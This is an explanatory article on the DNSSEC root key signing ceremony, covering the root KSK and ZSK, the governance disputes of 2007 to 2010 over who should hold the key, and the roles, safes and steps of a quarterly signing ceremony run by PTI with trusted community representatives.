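# The DNSSEC root key ceremony and its trusted community representatives

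## What does the DNS root key protect, and who runs it?

The DNSSEC root key ceremony is a filmed procedure in which a group of people use the cryptographic key at the top of the internet's naming system. It takes place about four times a year in one of two guarded facilities in the United States. It is run by Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names and addresses. Under its published rules, PTI needs volunteers from outside PTI, ICANN and the company Verisign to operate the equipment. These volunteers are called trusted community representatives (TCRs). The first ceremony was in June 2010, and the sixteen years of experience since then with a key that no single person can use are relevant to recent proposals to control large AI computing clusters with keys shared among several holders.

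### From the root to a website

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as www.example.org into the numerical address of a machine. A user's computer sends each lookup to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider, an employer or a company such as Google. If the resolver has no stored replies, it starts at the DNS root zone, the short master list of where to find each top-level domain, such as .org or .fr. A root server replies with the addresses of the .org servers. Those servers reply with the addresses of the example.org servers, which supply the site's address. The resolver stores each reply temporarily, often for a day or two at the upper levels, so most lookups never reach the root.

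The original DNS had no strong means of checking any of these replies. In one of the simplest attacks, described in *DNS Threat Analysis* (Atkins and Austein, 2004), someone who can see the query sends a false reply that arrives before the true one. An attacker who can't see the query can instead provoke a resolver into sending one and try to get a matching forgery in first, according to CircleID's *OARC 40* (2023), a report on a workshop of DNS specialists. Once a resolver has stored a false address, it sends that address to all its users.

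### A chain of signatures

DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) uses digital signatures to let a computer check that a DNS answer has not been forged. The manager of each zone (one level's list of records, such as the one for .org) has a pair of keys. The manager makes signatures with the private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check them with the public key.

The resolver must also check the public key, because a forger could send a false key along with the false reply. To allow this check, the root zone contains a "delegation signer" (DS) record for .org, which is a short fingerprint of .org's key, signed by the root. The .org zone contains a similar record for example.org. *ss2DNS* (2024), a paper on DNS security, describes how a resolver can start at the root and use each DS record to check the keys of the level below.

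The root has no level above it, so a resolver needs a trust anchor, which is the public half of the root's top key, stored in the software that checks DNSSEC signatures. Cloudflare, a company that runs DNS services, describes trust in the root as assumed rather than derived from a parent. *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2024), a draft technical standard, says the reason for trusting the anchor comes from outside the DNSSEC protocol. The guarded rooms, cameras and outside volunteers are meant to provide that reason.

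### Why the root has two keys

Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone, signs it every day, so the key it uses has to be in a machine that can work without a group of people present. The trust anchor, by contrast, is copied into resolvers all over the world. According to *Rolling the root key* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, there is no convenient way to get a new one into all of them quickly, so each root key has served for about eight years. A key that must last that long should be taken out of storage as rarely as possible.

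The key signing key (KSK) is the root's top key and signs only the set of keys used at the root. The zone signing key (ZSK), which Verisign holds, signs the contents of the zone. Verisign replaces the ZSK every quarter, and resolvers don't need an update because the KSK signs each new ZSK. The current KSK, KSK-2024, took over on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp domain.

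The operator's published rules for managing the KSK are in ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), or DPS, and with them one can follow a signature all the way down to .org:

1. Verisign generates a ZSK and sends its public half to PTI.
2. At the ceremony PTI uses the KSK to sign the root's key set, which contains the public halves of both keys. It signs nine versions, one for each ten-day slot of the coming quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that neighbouring ones overlap.
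3. Verisign puts the current version into the root zone and signs the zone's other authoritative records with the ZSK. One of these is the DS record for .org.
4. A validating resolver, meaning a server that looks up names for users and rejects answers whose signatures fail, fetches the key set and checks it against its trust anchor. If the signature is good, the resolver accepts the ZSK.
5. It uses the ZSK to check the DS record for .org, compares the fingerprint in that record with .org's own key, and carries on in the same way to example.org.

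Cloudflare published a real key set from 2015. It contains two keys, a KSK marked with the code 257 and a ZSK marked with 256. Its one signature was valid from 30 August to 13 September and carries 19036, the key tag of the first KSK.

### Who does what

| Party | Work at the root | Key it holds |
|---|---|---|
| PTI | Checks requests to change the root zone; runs the ceremonies | KSK |
| ICANN | Contracts with PTI and Verisign; provides PTI's staff and facilities | None of its own |
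| Verisign | Makes the changes, signs the zone and distributes it | ZSK |
| Twelve root server operators | Provide the zone to the public from 13 named servers | None |
| Managers of top-level domains | Sign their own zones; submit DS records to PTI | Their own keys |
| Operators of validating resolvers | Keep the trust anchor up to date; check signatures | Only the public half of the KSK |

The DPS and other official documents often appear under the name IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority), the old name for the functions PTI now performs. In practice, "IANA", "PTI" and "the operator" mean the same people here.

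The organisations in the table are not all equally separate. PTI uses ICANN's property and staff, and a committee of representatives from both bodies approves all critical decisions about the KSK. PTI and Verisign are more strictly separated. Nobody with a role in controlling the KSK may have a role in controlling the ZSK, and neither organisation can produce a properly signed root zone without the other's signature. The root server operators have no say over the data. If one of them altered a signed record, the signature would no longer match and validating resolvers would reject it. Resolver operators have more freedom than anyone else in the table because each decides whether to check signatures.

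The private half of the KSK is kept in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, Los Angeles and Culpeper, Virginia. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and uses it without revealing it. Opening, dropping or shaking the device makes it destroy its data, according to ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023).

Access to the key depends on m-of-n control, which requires any m of n holders to act together to use a key. This guards against a single dishonest or absent holder. Ordinary use of the KSK requires three of seven holders. Recovering a backup requires five of seven and relies on a mathematical method of splitting a secret into shares.

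IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists two kinds of active TCR, one for each of these tasks. A crypto officer (CO) holds a physical key to a safe deposit box at one of the sites. The box contains a smartcard, and activating the HSM takes three of the site's seven officers. A recovery key share holder (RKSH) keeps a smartcard elsewhere, in a tamper-evident bag. Decrypting a backup of the KSK takes five of the seven RKSH cards. The backup stays in the operator's facilities.

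### What a thief of the KSK could do

An attacker with the private half of the KSK could generate a false ZSK and sign a key set containing it. They could then use that ZSK to sign a false root zone, in which the DS record for .org contains the fingerprint of another key they made. They could forge the records below that in the same way, down to example.org, and a validating resolver would accept every signature as valid.

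Whoever holds the root key, including a thief, can forge records for any zone by signing a chain of keys that leads to them. Engineers disagreed about this before the root was signed. Paul Hoffman wrote on a mailing list in 2007 that the root key controls only the contents of the root and no level below it. Simon (2007), in *DNSSEC to be strangled at birth*, called this false because the holder could sign such a chain. Hoffman's description is correct in a narrow sense, since a resolver would reject a record of example.org signed directly with the root key. The forger has to replace .org's key first, which adds work but doesn't prevent the forgery.

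The thief would still need a way to deliver the forged answers to users, such as control of a network that their queries cross. *The reduced risk of redirected query traffic* (2024) examines another route, in which the attacker forges the reply that tells a resolver where the root servers are. The resolver then sends its root queries to a rogue server, whose owner can read them and can alter unsigned data undetected. An owner who also had the stolen KSK could alter signed data undetected too, which the rogue server alone does not allow.

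In 2013, contributors to discussions at the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, disagreed about how practical it would be to misuse the root key. A contributor to *Practical issues deploying DNSSEC into the home* (2013) thought that a holder of the key could build a fake hierarchy with relatively few changes and show it only to chosen targets, but that this would be expensive and useless for mass surveillance. Nicholas Weaver, in another thread, expected spoofing to be difficult even with the root key. Wander (2013) replied in *A reminder, the Network is the Enemy* that an attacker who could get the KSK from one American corporation could presumably get the ZSK from another, and that the second corporation also has the keys for .com.

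Wander's reply shows that the ceremony's protection is limited. A thief with only the ZSK could sign a false DS record for .org that would pass validation, because the genuine KSK has signed that ZSK. The volunteers do not help guard the ZSK. Verisign's practice statement (2024) requires at least two trusted persons for access to its HSMs, whereas PTI's rules require at least seven.

The strongest reason to protect the KSK more heavily than the ZSK is that it is harder to replace. If the ZSK were stolen, PTI and Verisign could replace it without changing any resolvers, and every published signature authenticating the old key would expire within 21 days. For a stolen KSK, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) commits PTI to being able to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours, but resolvers around the world would then have to adopt it.

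All of that assumes that somebody notices the misuse, but a false root zone seen by only a few victims leaves no trace in the real one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) describes undetected theft or use of the key as "completely unacceptable". To reduce this risk, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that operators of top-level domains add their own signatures to the root's, so that misuse of the root's keys would be discovered quickly.

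The KSK also does not encrypt anything or carry traffic, no matter who holds it. It has no effect on resolvers that do not check signatures, which still serve a large share of users. A valid signature does not identify the company or person behind a domain name.

The people at a ceremony also cannot use the KSK against one country, because there it signs only the root's own keys. A crypto officer who objected to Cuba would have nothing specific to Cuba to refuse. Hallam-Baker (2013), in *A reminder, the Network is the Enemy*, feared that the US government might use sanctions law to stop the signing of Cuba's or Palestine's domain. This is a fair worry about the root as a whole, but it concerns the signature on a country's DS record, which PTI vets and Verisign signs with the ZSK.

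### The story of the seven keys

Newspapers have described this differently. *DNSSEC Root Key Split Among Seven People* (Schneier, 2010) reproduced an account from the month the root was first signed that said at least five of seven keyholders would have to meet at a US base after a major attack "to restart the system". ICANN replied to such articles in *The Problem with "The Seven Keys"* (2017), calling them "completely incorrect" and saying that no keys make the internet function or stop functioning.

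The numbers in the story are real, but they describe the recovery key share holders. Five of the seven holders' cards are needed to decrypt a backup of one signing key if the working copies are lost. This restores only the ability to sign the root's key set. ICANN counts 21 community members, in three groups of seven, among about fifty people who take a direct part in the ceremonies, and says each ceremony needs a dozen or more people. The community volunteers also cannot reach the HSM by themselves, because other people control the room and the safes.

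ICANN's denial still goes a little too far. If nobody ever used a KSK again, the signatures on the root's key set would expire, and validating resolvers would begin to fail on every name, signed or unsigned. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, warned of the same kind of failure for any validating resolver that lacked KSK-2024 on the day of the change. The failure would develop slowly. PTI schedules each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, and under its emergency plan it can generate an interim key without waiting for a ceremony. Resolver operators could install that key or turn off validation, and users whose resolvers never checked signatures would notice nothing.

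## Why were outsiders given a part in controlling the key?

ICANN brought in outsiders in 2010 to win trust for a key that would otherwise have been entirely under American control. Three American bodies already controlled what went into the root zone. ICANN checked requested changes and Verisign made them, much as they do now, but the US Department of Commerce had to authorise each change before Verisign could make it. Some governments resented the department's role. Signing the root would also require someone to hold the key.

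### The "master key" reports of 2007

The public dispute began over a draft technical plan for signing the root, which few people had read. The US Department of Homeland Security was paying for the plan, and in late 2006 it sent the draft to about thirty experts in eight countries. According to the Internet Governance Project, an alliance of academics who study internet policy, the draft dealt mainly with a single "Root Key Operator", which would be either a government agency or a contractor. It offered an alternative with several operators, each with its own key. It also mentioned splitting one key among several holders, which was the option closest to today's arrangement, but discounted the idea.

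People from countries that had not received the draft heard about it at an ICANN meeting in Lisbon in March 2007. *Department of Homeland and Security wants master key for DNS* (Ermert and Morris, 2007), published by the German news site Heise, reported that the US Department of Homeland Security wanted the key "solidly in the hands of the US government". Douglas Maughan, the official in charge of the research, denied this. According to *Owning The Keys To The Internet* (Waterman, 2007), he said that the draft did not propose who the operator should be, and that the next version would make clear that it could be a body outside the US government. He called the idea that such a trusted body would use the key to forge addresses "just silly".

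Maughan was right about the draft, and the Internet Governance Project later described the Heise story as "based largely on perception". But in August 2006 the department's own consultants had already listed ownership of the keys, and mistrust of the US government's intentions, as possible barriers to DNSSEC. Maughan's answer relied on the good character of whoever would hold the key, so it could not reassure people who doubted that character. Bernard Turcotte, the head of Canada's domain registry, thought the United States had handled its oversight very well, but even he worried about friction if it went ahead alone.

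### Several operators, each with its own key

Kuerbis and Mueller (2007), in *Securing The Root*, proposed to take the key out of governments' hands altogether. Brenden Kuerbis and Milton Mueller worked at the Internet Governance Project, which presented their plan in Washington on 17 May 2007 as an answer to the controversy. A small number of non-governmental organisations would become root key operators. The Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007) describes the procedure:

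1. Each operator generates its own KSK and ZSK, sends the public halves to the company that maintains the root zone (then as now Verisign), and publishes its KSK as a trust anchor.
2. The maintainer puts all the public keys into one key set, and every operator signs the whole set.
3. Each operator signs its own copy of the root zone with its ZSK and returns the copy.
4. The maintainer merges the copies and publishes the result.

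A resolver could then check the root with any one of the KSKs.

There were good arguments for this. Every country's domain depends on an entry in the root, and the Commerce Department's authorisation gave one government power over the other countries' entries. Kuerbis and Mueller thought that step was provocative, and also unnecessary because the root zone is a small public file that anyone can check. Their plan would also have handled failures better. If one operator lost its key or had to close, resolvers that already trusted another operator's key could carry on, whereas if today's single KSK were lost, every resolver operator would need a new trust anchor. The operators and the maintainer would also have checked each other. The maintainer would compare the operators' copies and detect any alterations, and the operators could detect any change the maintainer made on its own.

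Thierry Moreau, a security consultant, pointed out in a comment on the proposal that an operator could also disagree openly. If it objected to one country's record, it could remove that record and sign the edited zone, and the difference would show in the published signatures.

But one key would also have been enough for a forger. A thief who stole one operator's keys, or a government that pressured one operator, could have forged the root for every resolver that trusted that operator. Comparing the copies before publication would not have prevented this, since the forger could send a false zone straight to the victims. The proposal let resolver administrators decide how many keys had to agree, but the more keys they required, the less the plan would have protected them against an operator's failure.

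The size of a DNS answer also limited the number of operators. All the root's keys have to fit into a single answer, and *Parties involved in Signing the Root*, from a working group of At-Large, ICANN's body for ordinary users, put the maximum at fewer than ten. With two keys each, that would have allowed four operators and left one space for replacing a key. Kuerbis and Mueller had not settled who the operators should be, and they thought operators might need a special legal status to limit their liability.

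### The rival plans of 2008

The Commerce Department wanted to keep its role. In July 2008, Meredith Baker of NTIA, the department's agency for internet policy, told ICANN in a letter titled *Improving Institutional Confidence in ICANN* that the department had no plans to hand over management of the root zone file.

On 2 September, ICANN proposed to edit the root zone and sign it with both keys, leaving Verisign only to distribute it. ICANN's *Proposal To Sign the Root Zone Made Public* (2008) argues that the organisation that checks a change with the manager of a top-level domain should also sign the result before passing it on. Richard Lamb, who later helped to design ICANN's procedures, compared the two plans that October and said that under ICANN's plan, the community would decide who handled the KSK, how and where.

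Verisign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) followed three weeks later and resembled the present ceremony in many ways. It would have given control of the KSK to the twelve root server operators, on the ground that a single organisation is "subject to failure or capture". Each operator would have had a PIN and a plastic key containing a chip. Five of the twelve would have had to insert their keys before the HSM would sign anything. They would have met once a year in a filmed room in Mountain View, California, to sign twelve monthly versions of the key set. Verisign would have looked after the equipment and signed the zone itself with the ZSK.

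Verisign's critics liked its plan to split the key among root server operators, but thought a threshold of five holders was too low. The Internet Governance Project's *VeriSign's plan to sign the root* (2008) counted ten of the thirteen root servers as run by operators under US law, and six as run by operators over which the US government had substantial influence. All five holders could therefore have come from those six. The project wanted a threshold above six, and preferably above ten, or a different group of holders based in several countries. It admitted that a higher threshold would make it harder to get enough holders together. When a reader asked whether the holders it had in mind would be able to do the job, or willing to pay to do it, the project had no particular candidates to suggest.

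In October the department asked for public comment on six models, set out in NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008). The fourth resembled ICANN's plan and the fifth Verisign's. The sixth was m-of-n control, which could be combined with any of the others. It applied only to the KSK, because the ZSK is used much more often, and NTIA left both m and n open. The department would still have authorised changes under all six models, so none met Kuerbis and Mueller's central demand. Some engineers had little patience with the argument. In CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root*, one of them described a joint reply whose signatories urged the department to start signing soon and were content with either of the parties already trusted to put information into the root.

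### Volunteers instead of organisations

By May 2009 the department had decided that Verisign should manage the ZSK and that Verisign and ICANN should work together on the KSK. Dengate Thrush (2009), the chairman of ICANN's board, replied that ICANN should manage the KSK, partly because this was most likely to gain the community's support. He also insisted that any arrangement would be interim, but the division of work is still in place seventeen years later.

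*DNSSEC for the Root Zone* (Lamb, Abley and Larson, 2009) presented the joint design that November. The design kept Verisign's idea of splitting control but replaced the root server operators with individuals. People from bodies such as the Internet Society and the regional address registries would serve as crypto officers and as holders of the backup key shares.

Lamb had explained in the 2008 talk why ICANN might want such help. Anyone can generate a key and sign a copy of the root, but a KSK has no value unless everyone agrees to trust and use it. Nobody could order a network operator in Brazil or Russia to install ICANN's trust anchor, so ICANN had to give operators a reason to install it.

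In April 2010 ICANN called for volunteers and referred them to a paper called *Trusted Community Representatives – Proposed Approach to Root Key Management* for details. *Trusted Community Representatives* (Brent, 2010), a letter from ICANN's chief operating officer to the heads of its committees, gave the terms. Crypto officers should expect to travel to their site up to four times a year. Recovery key share holders would each keep their smartcard in a bank's safe deposit box, prove once a year that they still had it, and come to the United States at fairly short notice if called. The appointments were provisional because ICANN first wanted to see whether the approach would work when it generated the key.

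ICANN's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) says the purpose was to improve confidence in DNSSEC and its acceptance "among the wider Internet community". It barred anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the Commerce Department. The 21 people chosen that June came from 18 countries. Four were listed under the United States, including two crypto officers for the East Coast site, one for the West Coast site and one recovery key share holder. Acting required three crypto officers at either site or five recovery key share holders, so no group large enough to act could be wholly American. The Internet Governance Project had wanted Verisign's plan to meet the same test. At least five of the 21 had signed replies to the 2008 inquiry, including Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols.

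At the first ceremony, in Culpeper on 16 June 2010, the participants generated the KSK and signed the first key sets. At the second, near Los Angeles on 12 July, they loaded a copy of the key into the HSMs there. The root servers had been giving out a signed zone with dummy keys, so that nobody could depend on the signatures too early, and they published the real keys on 15 July.

The volunteers control much less than Kuerbis and Mueller's operators would have done:

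| | Kuerbis and Mueller's plan | Verisign's plan | The scheme of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | A few non-governmental organisations | Twelve root server operators | 21 individuals |
| What each holds | A complete KSK and ZSK | A plastic key and a PIN | The key to a deposit box, or a smartcard for the backup |
| What the holders help to sign | The key set and the root's contents | The key set | The key set |
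| Who keeps the hardware | Each operator | Verisign | ICANN (now PTI) |
| What one holder can do alone | Sign a root zone that some resolvers would accept | Nothing | Nothing |

The crypto officers have something closer to a veto. In *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Kletnieks (2010) wrote that the only real requirement was for the outsiders to hold enough shares that ICANN could not sign without them. The rules for ordinary signing follow this principle, though Kletnieks used different figures as an illustration. The officers cannot use their veto against a single country's record, as one of Kuerbis and Mueller's operators could have done.

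### After American oversight

Involving volunteers did not reduce the Commerce Department's power. Under the 2009 design, the department still authorised every change to the root zone, including a new KSK, and checked that ICANN had followed its procedures. This ended on 1 October 2016, when the department let its contract with ICANN expire. ICANN had set up PTI to perform the IANA functions, and Verisign now maintained the root zone under a contract with ICANN. No government authorises changes any more. Kuerbis and Mueller had wanted to end government authorisation, but they had also wanted to spread the signing among several organisations, which did not happen.

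Little changed at the ceremonies, where the representatives kept the same tasks and thresholds. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020) puts PTI's name on the operator's rules but states that the text is based on one Verisign wrote for its certificate business between 1996 and 2004. Both facilities are still in the United States, and California law governs the DPS. American courts therefore have jurisdiction over PTI, its staff and every working copy of the KSK, wherever the representatives come from.

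The disputes of 2007 to 2010 were mostly about who the holders should be, and much less about where to put the hardware, but some of the arguments also apply to the question of a site abroad. The Internet Governance Project held that any threshold should limit one government's influence, and there is little point in recruiting holders from 18 countries for that purpose if one government can seize all the equipment. Verisign's plan even allowed selected root server operators, three of which were based abroad, to keep copies of the key, since a copy would have been useless without five holders to unlock it.

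Verisign, however, pointed out that the root server operators as a group lacked the facilities to store such a key safely. A foreign site would mean more guarded rooms to build and audit, and would give another government physical access to a copy of the key. It also might not achieve much, because PTI is a California corporation, and a court could order it to use or withhold the key in Geneva just as it could in Culpeper. To be beyond the reach of American law, the site would need a separate operator with its own authority to sign, which is close to what Kuerbis and Mueller proposed.

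## What happens at a signing ceremony?

At a routine signing ceremony, PTI's staff and at least three crypto officers take an HSM out of a safe, use the KSK to sign the root's keys for the coming quarter, and lock everything away again. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* records a recent one, which began at 1 p.m. on 12 August 2026 at the site in El Segundo, near Los Angeles. PTI signed the ZSK for October to December and destroyed two old HSMs. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists signing for the first quarter of 2027 as the only task for ceremony 63, on 12 November.

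The main steps are the same each time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) specifies what every ceremony script must contain. *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023), by Duane Wessels of Verisign, describes the signing at ceremony 46 in August 2022.

### Verisign's request

A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign generates a key signing request (KSR), a file of the nine key sets that PTI is to sign for the coming quarter. According to ICANN's DPS, each set is already signed with the ZSK, which shows that whoever made the request has its private key. Verisign sends the file over an encrypted connection to a PTI web server, which checks that the sender is Verisign.

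The signing computer never connects to a network, so someone has to carry the file to it on a USB stick. A forger who swapped the file on the way could have a false ZSK signed with the genuine KSK without stealing either real key. PTI's security staff therefore calculate a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with Verisign's by telephone or another separate channel. The people at the ceremony can then check the hash again.

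### Who has to be there

Five kinds of people have to act before anyone can use the KSK. Each can do something that the others cannot, and each depends on the others for the rest:

| Role | What this person contributes | Why this isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator (staff) | Carries out most of the script; holds the guard key, which turns one of the two locks on every deposit box | Needs the internal witness to enter the ceremony room or the safe room; knows neither safe's combination |
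| Internal witness (staff) | Checks that the administrator follows the script and records any departure from it | Needs the administrator to enter the safe room; has no key or combination |
| Safe security controller 1 (staff) | Knows the combination of the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs | Needs the administrator and the witness as escorts |
| Safe security controller 2 (staff) | Knows the combination of the credentials safe, which contains the deposit boxes | Needs the same escorts; the boxes inside have their own locks |
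| Crypto officer (volunteer) | Holds the key to the second lock on one deposit box | Needs an escort at all times, the guard key, and two other officers to activate the HSM |

Nobody may do both controller jobs or work at both sites. Each safe has two controllers, either of whom can open it, and it gets a new combination when one of them leaves.

The DPS requires at least seven trusted persons: one administrator, one witness, two controllers and three crypto officers. Nobody may hold two trusted roles, so they must be seven different people. Four are staff and three are volunteers, so under the rules neither group can sign without the other. ICANN estimates that if 5% of trusted persons are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million.

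A real ceremony needs more than seven people, because two other authorised people have to stay in the ceremony room while the administrator and the witness are in the safe room. The 2022 procedure therefore adds a second internal witness and a system administrator, making nine. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds a second ceremony administrator, a member of the security staff, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign, which brings the minimum to 13. PTI also tries to have a fourth crypto officer there in case one of the three cannot finish the job. Four attended ceremony 57 in April 2025, according to an account by one of them published by LACNIC (2025), the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean.

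### From the front door to the deposit boxes

Participants arrive about 90 minutes early to go through security. According to *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, an IANA help page, staff take them through the building 15 minutes before the start and have them sign an attendance sheet. The live broadcast begins when the ceremony starts.

The operator divides each site into seven tiers, and getting into one requires getting through those before it. The first three are the areas between the outside world and the ceremony room, which is tier 4. The DPS sets these barriers for the last three:

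- **Tier 5** is the safe room, a cage with its only entrance in the ceremony room. One ceremony administrator and one internal witness must enter together, and neither may stay there alone.
- **Tier 6** consists of the two safes. Opening both takes one of the two controllers for the equipment safe and one of the two for the credentials safe.
- **Tier 7** consists of the HSMs and the deposit boxes. Three crypto officers must use their metal keys to get out the smartcards that activate an HSM.

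At each box, the administrator turns the guard key and the officer turns the other, usually called the tenant key. The current DPS requires three officers to be present before anyone opens any box. This doesn't quite agree with the 2022 procedure, which allows a box's lock to be changed with only one officer at the ceremony if someone else may have had access to the key.

Reaching the equipment and activating it takes at least seven people, but fewer can reach the HSM itself. For maintenance, the 2022 procedure lets an administrator, a witness and one controller move equipment from the safe into the ceremony room with no volunteer present. The same three roles can reach the encrypted backups of the KSK. At such times, the HSM's resistance to tampering and the storage of the smartcards in the other safe protect the key.

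### Activating the HSM

Once the equipment and cards are in the ceremony room, the participants check the tamper-evident bags that held them, which show damage if anyone opens them. Each bag has a serial number recorded when it was sealed. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a volunteer who attends ceremonies in Culpeper describes checking the seals and serial numbers as part of the job. An intact bag with the right number is evidence that nobody has used its contents since it was sealed at an earlier ceremony.

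The signing computer is a laptop that starts from a read-only disc and connects directly to the HSM by cable. The administrator sets its clock by hand, to within three minutes of the correct time. PTI publishes the operating system for each ceremony and its hash, so outsiders can examine the software and see whether it has changed.

Three smartcards then go into the HSM, one after another, each with a PIN. IANA's published key management policy sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card. The policy also requires at least three officers to stay while the HSM is active.

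At ceremony 62, the HSM's activity log began 72 minutes after the scheduled start, and the first signing run began 49 minutes later.

### Reading out the hash

The administrator plugs in the USB stick and starts the signing program. The program checks the request, including the signatures made with the ZSK, and displays the dates and keys in each of the nine sets. It also displays the file's hash as 64 characters and as 32 ordinary words, which are easier to read aloud without mistakes. At ceremony 46, the list of words began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".

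CircleID describes the check that follows:

1. A representative of Verisign comes forward and proves their identity and employment.
2. The representative reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent.
3. The crypto officers and the others compare what they hear with the words on the screen.
4. If everything matches, the administrator tells the program to sign.

This is the officers' best opportunity to check what the KSK is about to sign. The check confirms that the file on the laptop is the one that came from Verisign, but not that Verisign has protected the private half of the ZSK. The officers also have to trust the program to sign the same file whose hash it displays. To support that trust, the DPS requires an external review of all critical parts of the signing software that PTI develops.

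Under the 2022 procedure, the representative may read the hash aloud over a speakerphone, or the signing system may check the new request automatically instead, by tracing it back to Verisign's previous one. PTI must still do its separate check before the ceremony in either case.

### Signing and locking up

The signing is quick. The program uses the KSK to sign all nine key sets and puts the signatures into a second file, the signed key response (SKR). It runs once in an ordinary quarter, but at ceremony 62 it ran four times, with the last run starting 16 minutes after the first. KSK-2024 was due to replace KSK-2017 during the quarter, so PTI needed one response to use if the change went to plan and others in case it had to be postponed or reversed.

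APNIC's author stresses that ICANN's staff carry out the signing from a script and that the volunteers never handle the cryptographic key directly. Crypto officers are "keyholders" only in the sense that they hold metal keys.

Afterwards, the staff deactivate the HSM, either by shutting it down or by inserting three cards again. Under the DPS, they should preferably use cards not needed for the activation, which lets any additional officers take part and shows that their cards still work. The equipment and cards go into new sealed bags, which participants sign, and then back into the two safes. Nobody may leave until this is finished.

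A member of PTI's security staff takes the USB stick containing the response, and PTI usually sends the file to Verisign the next day. Verisign checks the signatures against the published trust anchor and loads them into the system that produces the root zone.

A ceremony with no extra tasks takes about three hours, and PTI allowed four for ceremony 62. Small problems are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC had served for two years before attending a ceremony with no exceptions to the script, although officers attend only once or twice a year, so this would not have been many ceremonies. IANA's help page describes the participants discussing an exception and agreeing on a plan. Under the formal procedure, however, the ceremony administrator alone decides after consulting the internal witness, and crypto officers can object but not vote.

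### What the volunteers keep at home

PTI gives each crypto officer two metal keys to the deposit box, one as a spare. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires the officer to keep the key safe and to report anything that may have compromised it. The smartcard stays in the box in a sealed bag.

Anyone can look up the PIN, so an officer controls the card only through the box. A thief who stole the metal key would still need the guard key, the safe's combination and a way into the safe room. But someone already in the safe room with a drill wouldn't need the metal key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to drill boxes in an emergency if the physical keys are unavailable. The officers hold no secret that PTI would need, so without them PTI is restrained only by its own rules, the cameras and the other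 people in the room.

The officers' cards share a PIN, so a card taken from a drilled box works without its officer. If PTI had let each officer choose a secret PIN, the officers would have had a much firmer veto over signing, but a card would have become unusable whenever its officer died or forgot the PIN. A site can lose four of its seven cards and still sign, but a fifth loss would stop it from activating its HSMs in the normal way.

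Recovery key share holders keep their cards, which contain shares, or parts, of the storage master key. This key encrypts the backups of the KSK. PTI packs two shares in each holder's sealed bag, one from each of two sets. Holders need not attend routine ceremonies, but about every five years they travel to one so that PTI can test or update the cards.

IANA's policy requires the operator to keep two copies of the backup at each site, in sealed bags in the equipment safe beside the HSMs. Five holders who met on their own would have enough shares to rebuild the storage master key, but they would not have the backup it decrypts. Staff who took the backup could not decrypt it without that key.

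| | Crypto officer | Recovery key share holder |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps at home or in a bank | A metal key and a spare | A smartcard share in a sealed bag |
| What the operator keeps | The smartcard, the HSM and the guard key | The encrypted backup and the HSM |
| How many must act | Three of the seven at that site | Five of seven for both sites together |
| When PTI needs them | At every signing | When it has to rebuild the storage master key |

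Recovery holders have stronger control over their cards than crypto officers do, because the operator cannot get those cards by drilling a box in its own safe, but they are needed much less often. If an HSM already contains the storage master key, PTI can restore the KSK to it from the backup without the recovery holders, although it still needs crypto officers to activate the device. Under the policy, PTI calls on the recovery holders when both HSMs at a site need restoring. PTI's newer model of HSM replaces the storage master key with a "domain key", which the DPS allows either recovery holders or crypto officers to rebuild.

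### What one ceremony authorises

Ceremony 62 allowed Verisign to run the signed root zone from 1 October to the end of the year without anyone using the KSK again. Under the DPS, a new cycle of about 90 days starts on the first day of January, April, July and October. The first eight of the cycle's nine slots last ten days each, and the ninth covers the remaining days, so in the final quarter it lasts twelve.

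On this calendar, the first 21-day signature for the last quarter of 2026 runs from 1 to 22 October, the second from 11 October to 1 November, and the ninth from 20 December to 10 January. KSK-2024 took over on 11 October because the second slot began that day. In most slots, Verisign could switch to the next set up to eleven days late without any signature expiring. The first and last slots of a quarter each contain two ZSKs, so that resolvers have the incoming key before Verisign signs with it and can still check older signatures after Verisign stops using the outgoing key.

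PTI must sign at least 33 days before a quarter begins, so the deadline for ceremony 62 was 29 August. It also cannot sign too early, because no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future unless disaster rules apply. The last signature from ceremony 62 expires on 10 January 2027, so PTI could not have created that signature before 14 July. That left about six and a half weeks in which to sign.

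PTI usually holds the January–February and July–August ceremonies in California and the other two in Virginia, so each site's officers share two ceremonies a year. PTI tries to set the date six months ahead, after asking the volunteer officers when they are free, and reserves the following day as a backup.

Because the deadline is early, a failed ceremony would not cause trouble immediately. If ceremony 62 had produced nothing, Verisign would still have had signatures from the previous ceremony, the last of which was valid until 10 October, 59 days after ceremony 62. Even a ceremony on the last permitted day leaves about six weeks before the existing signatures expire. So an officer who stayed away or refused to take part could not break the DNS that day, and PTI would have time to look for another way to sign.

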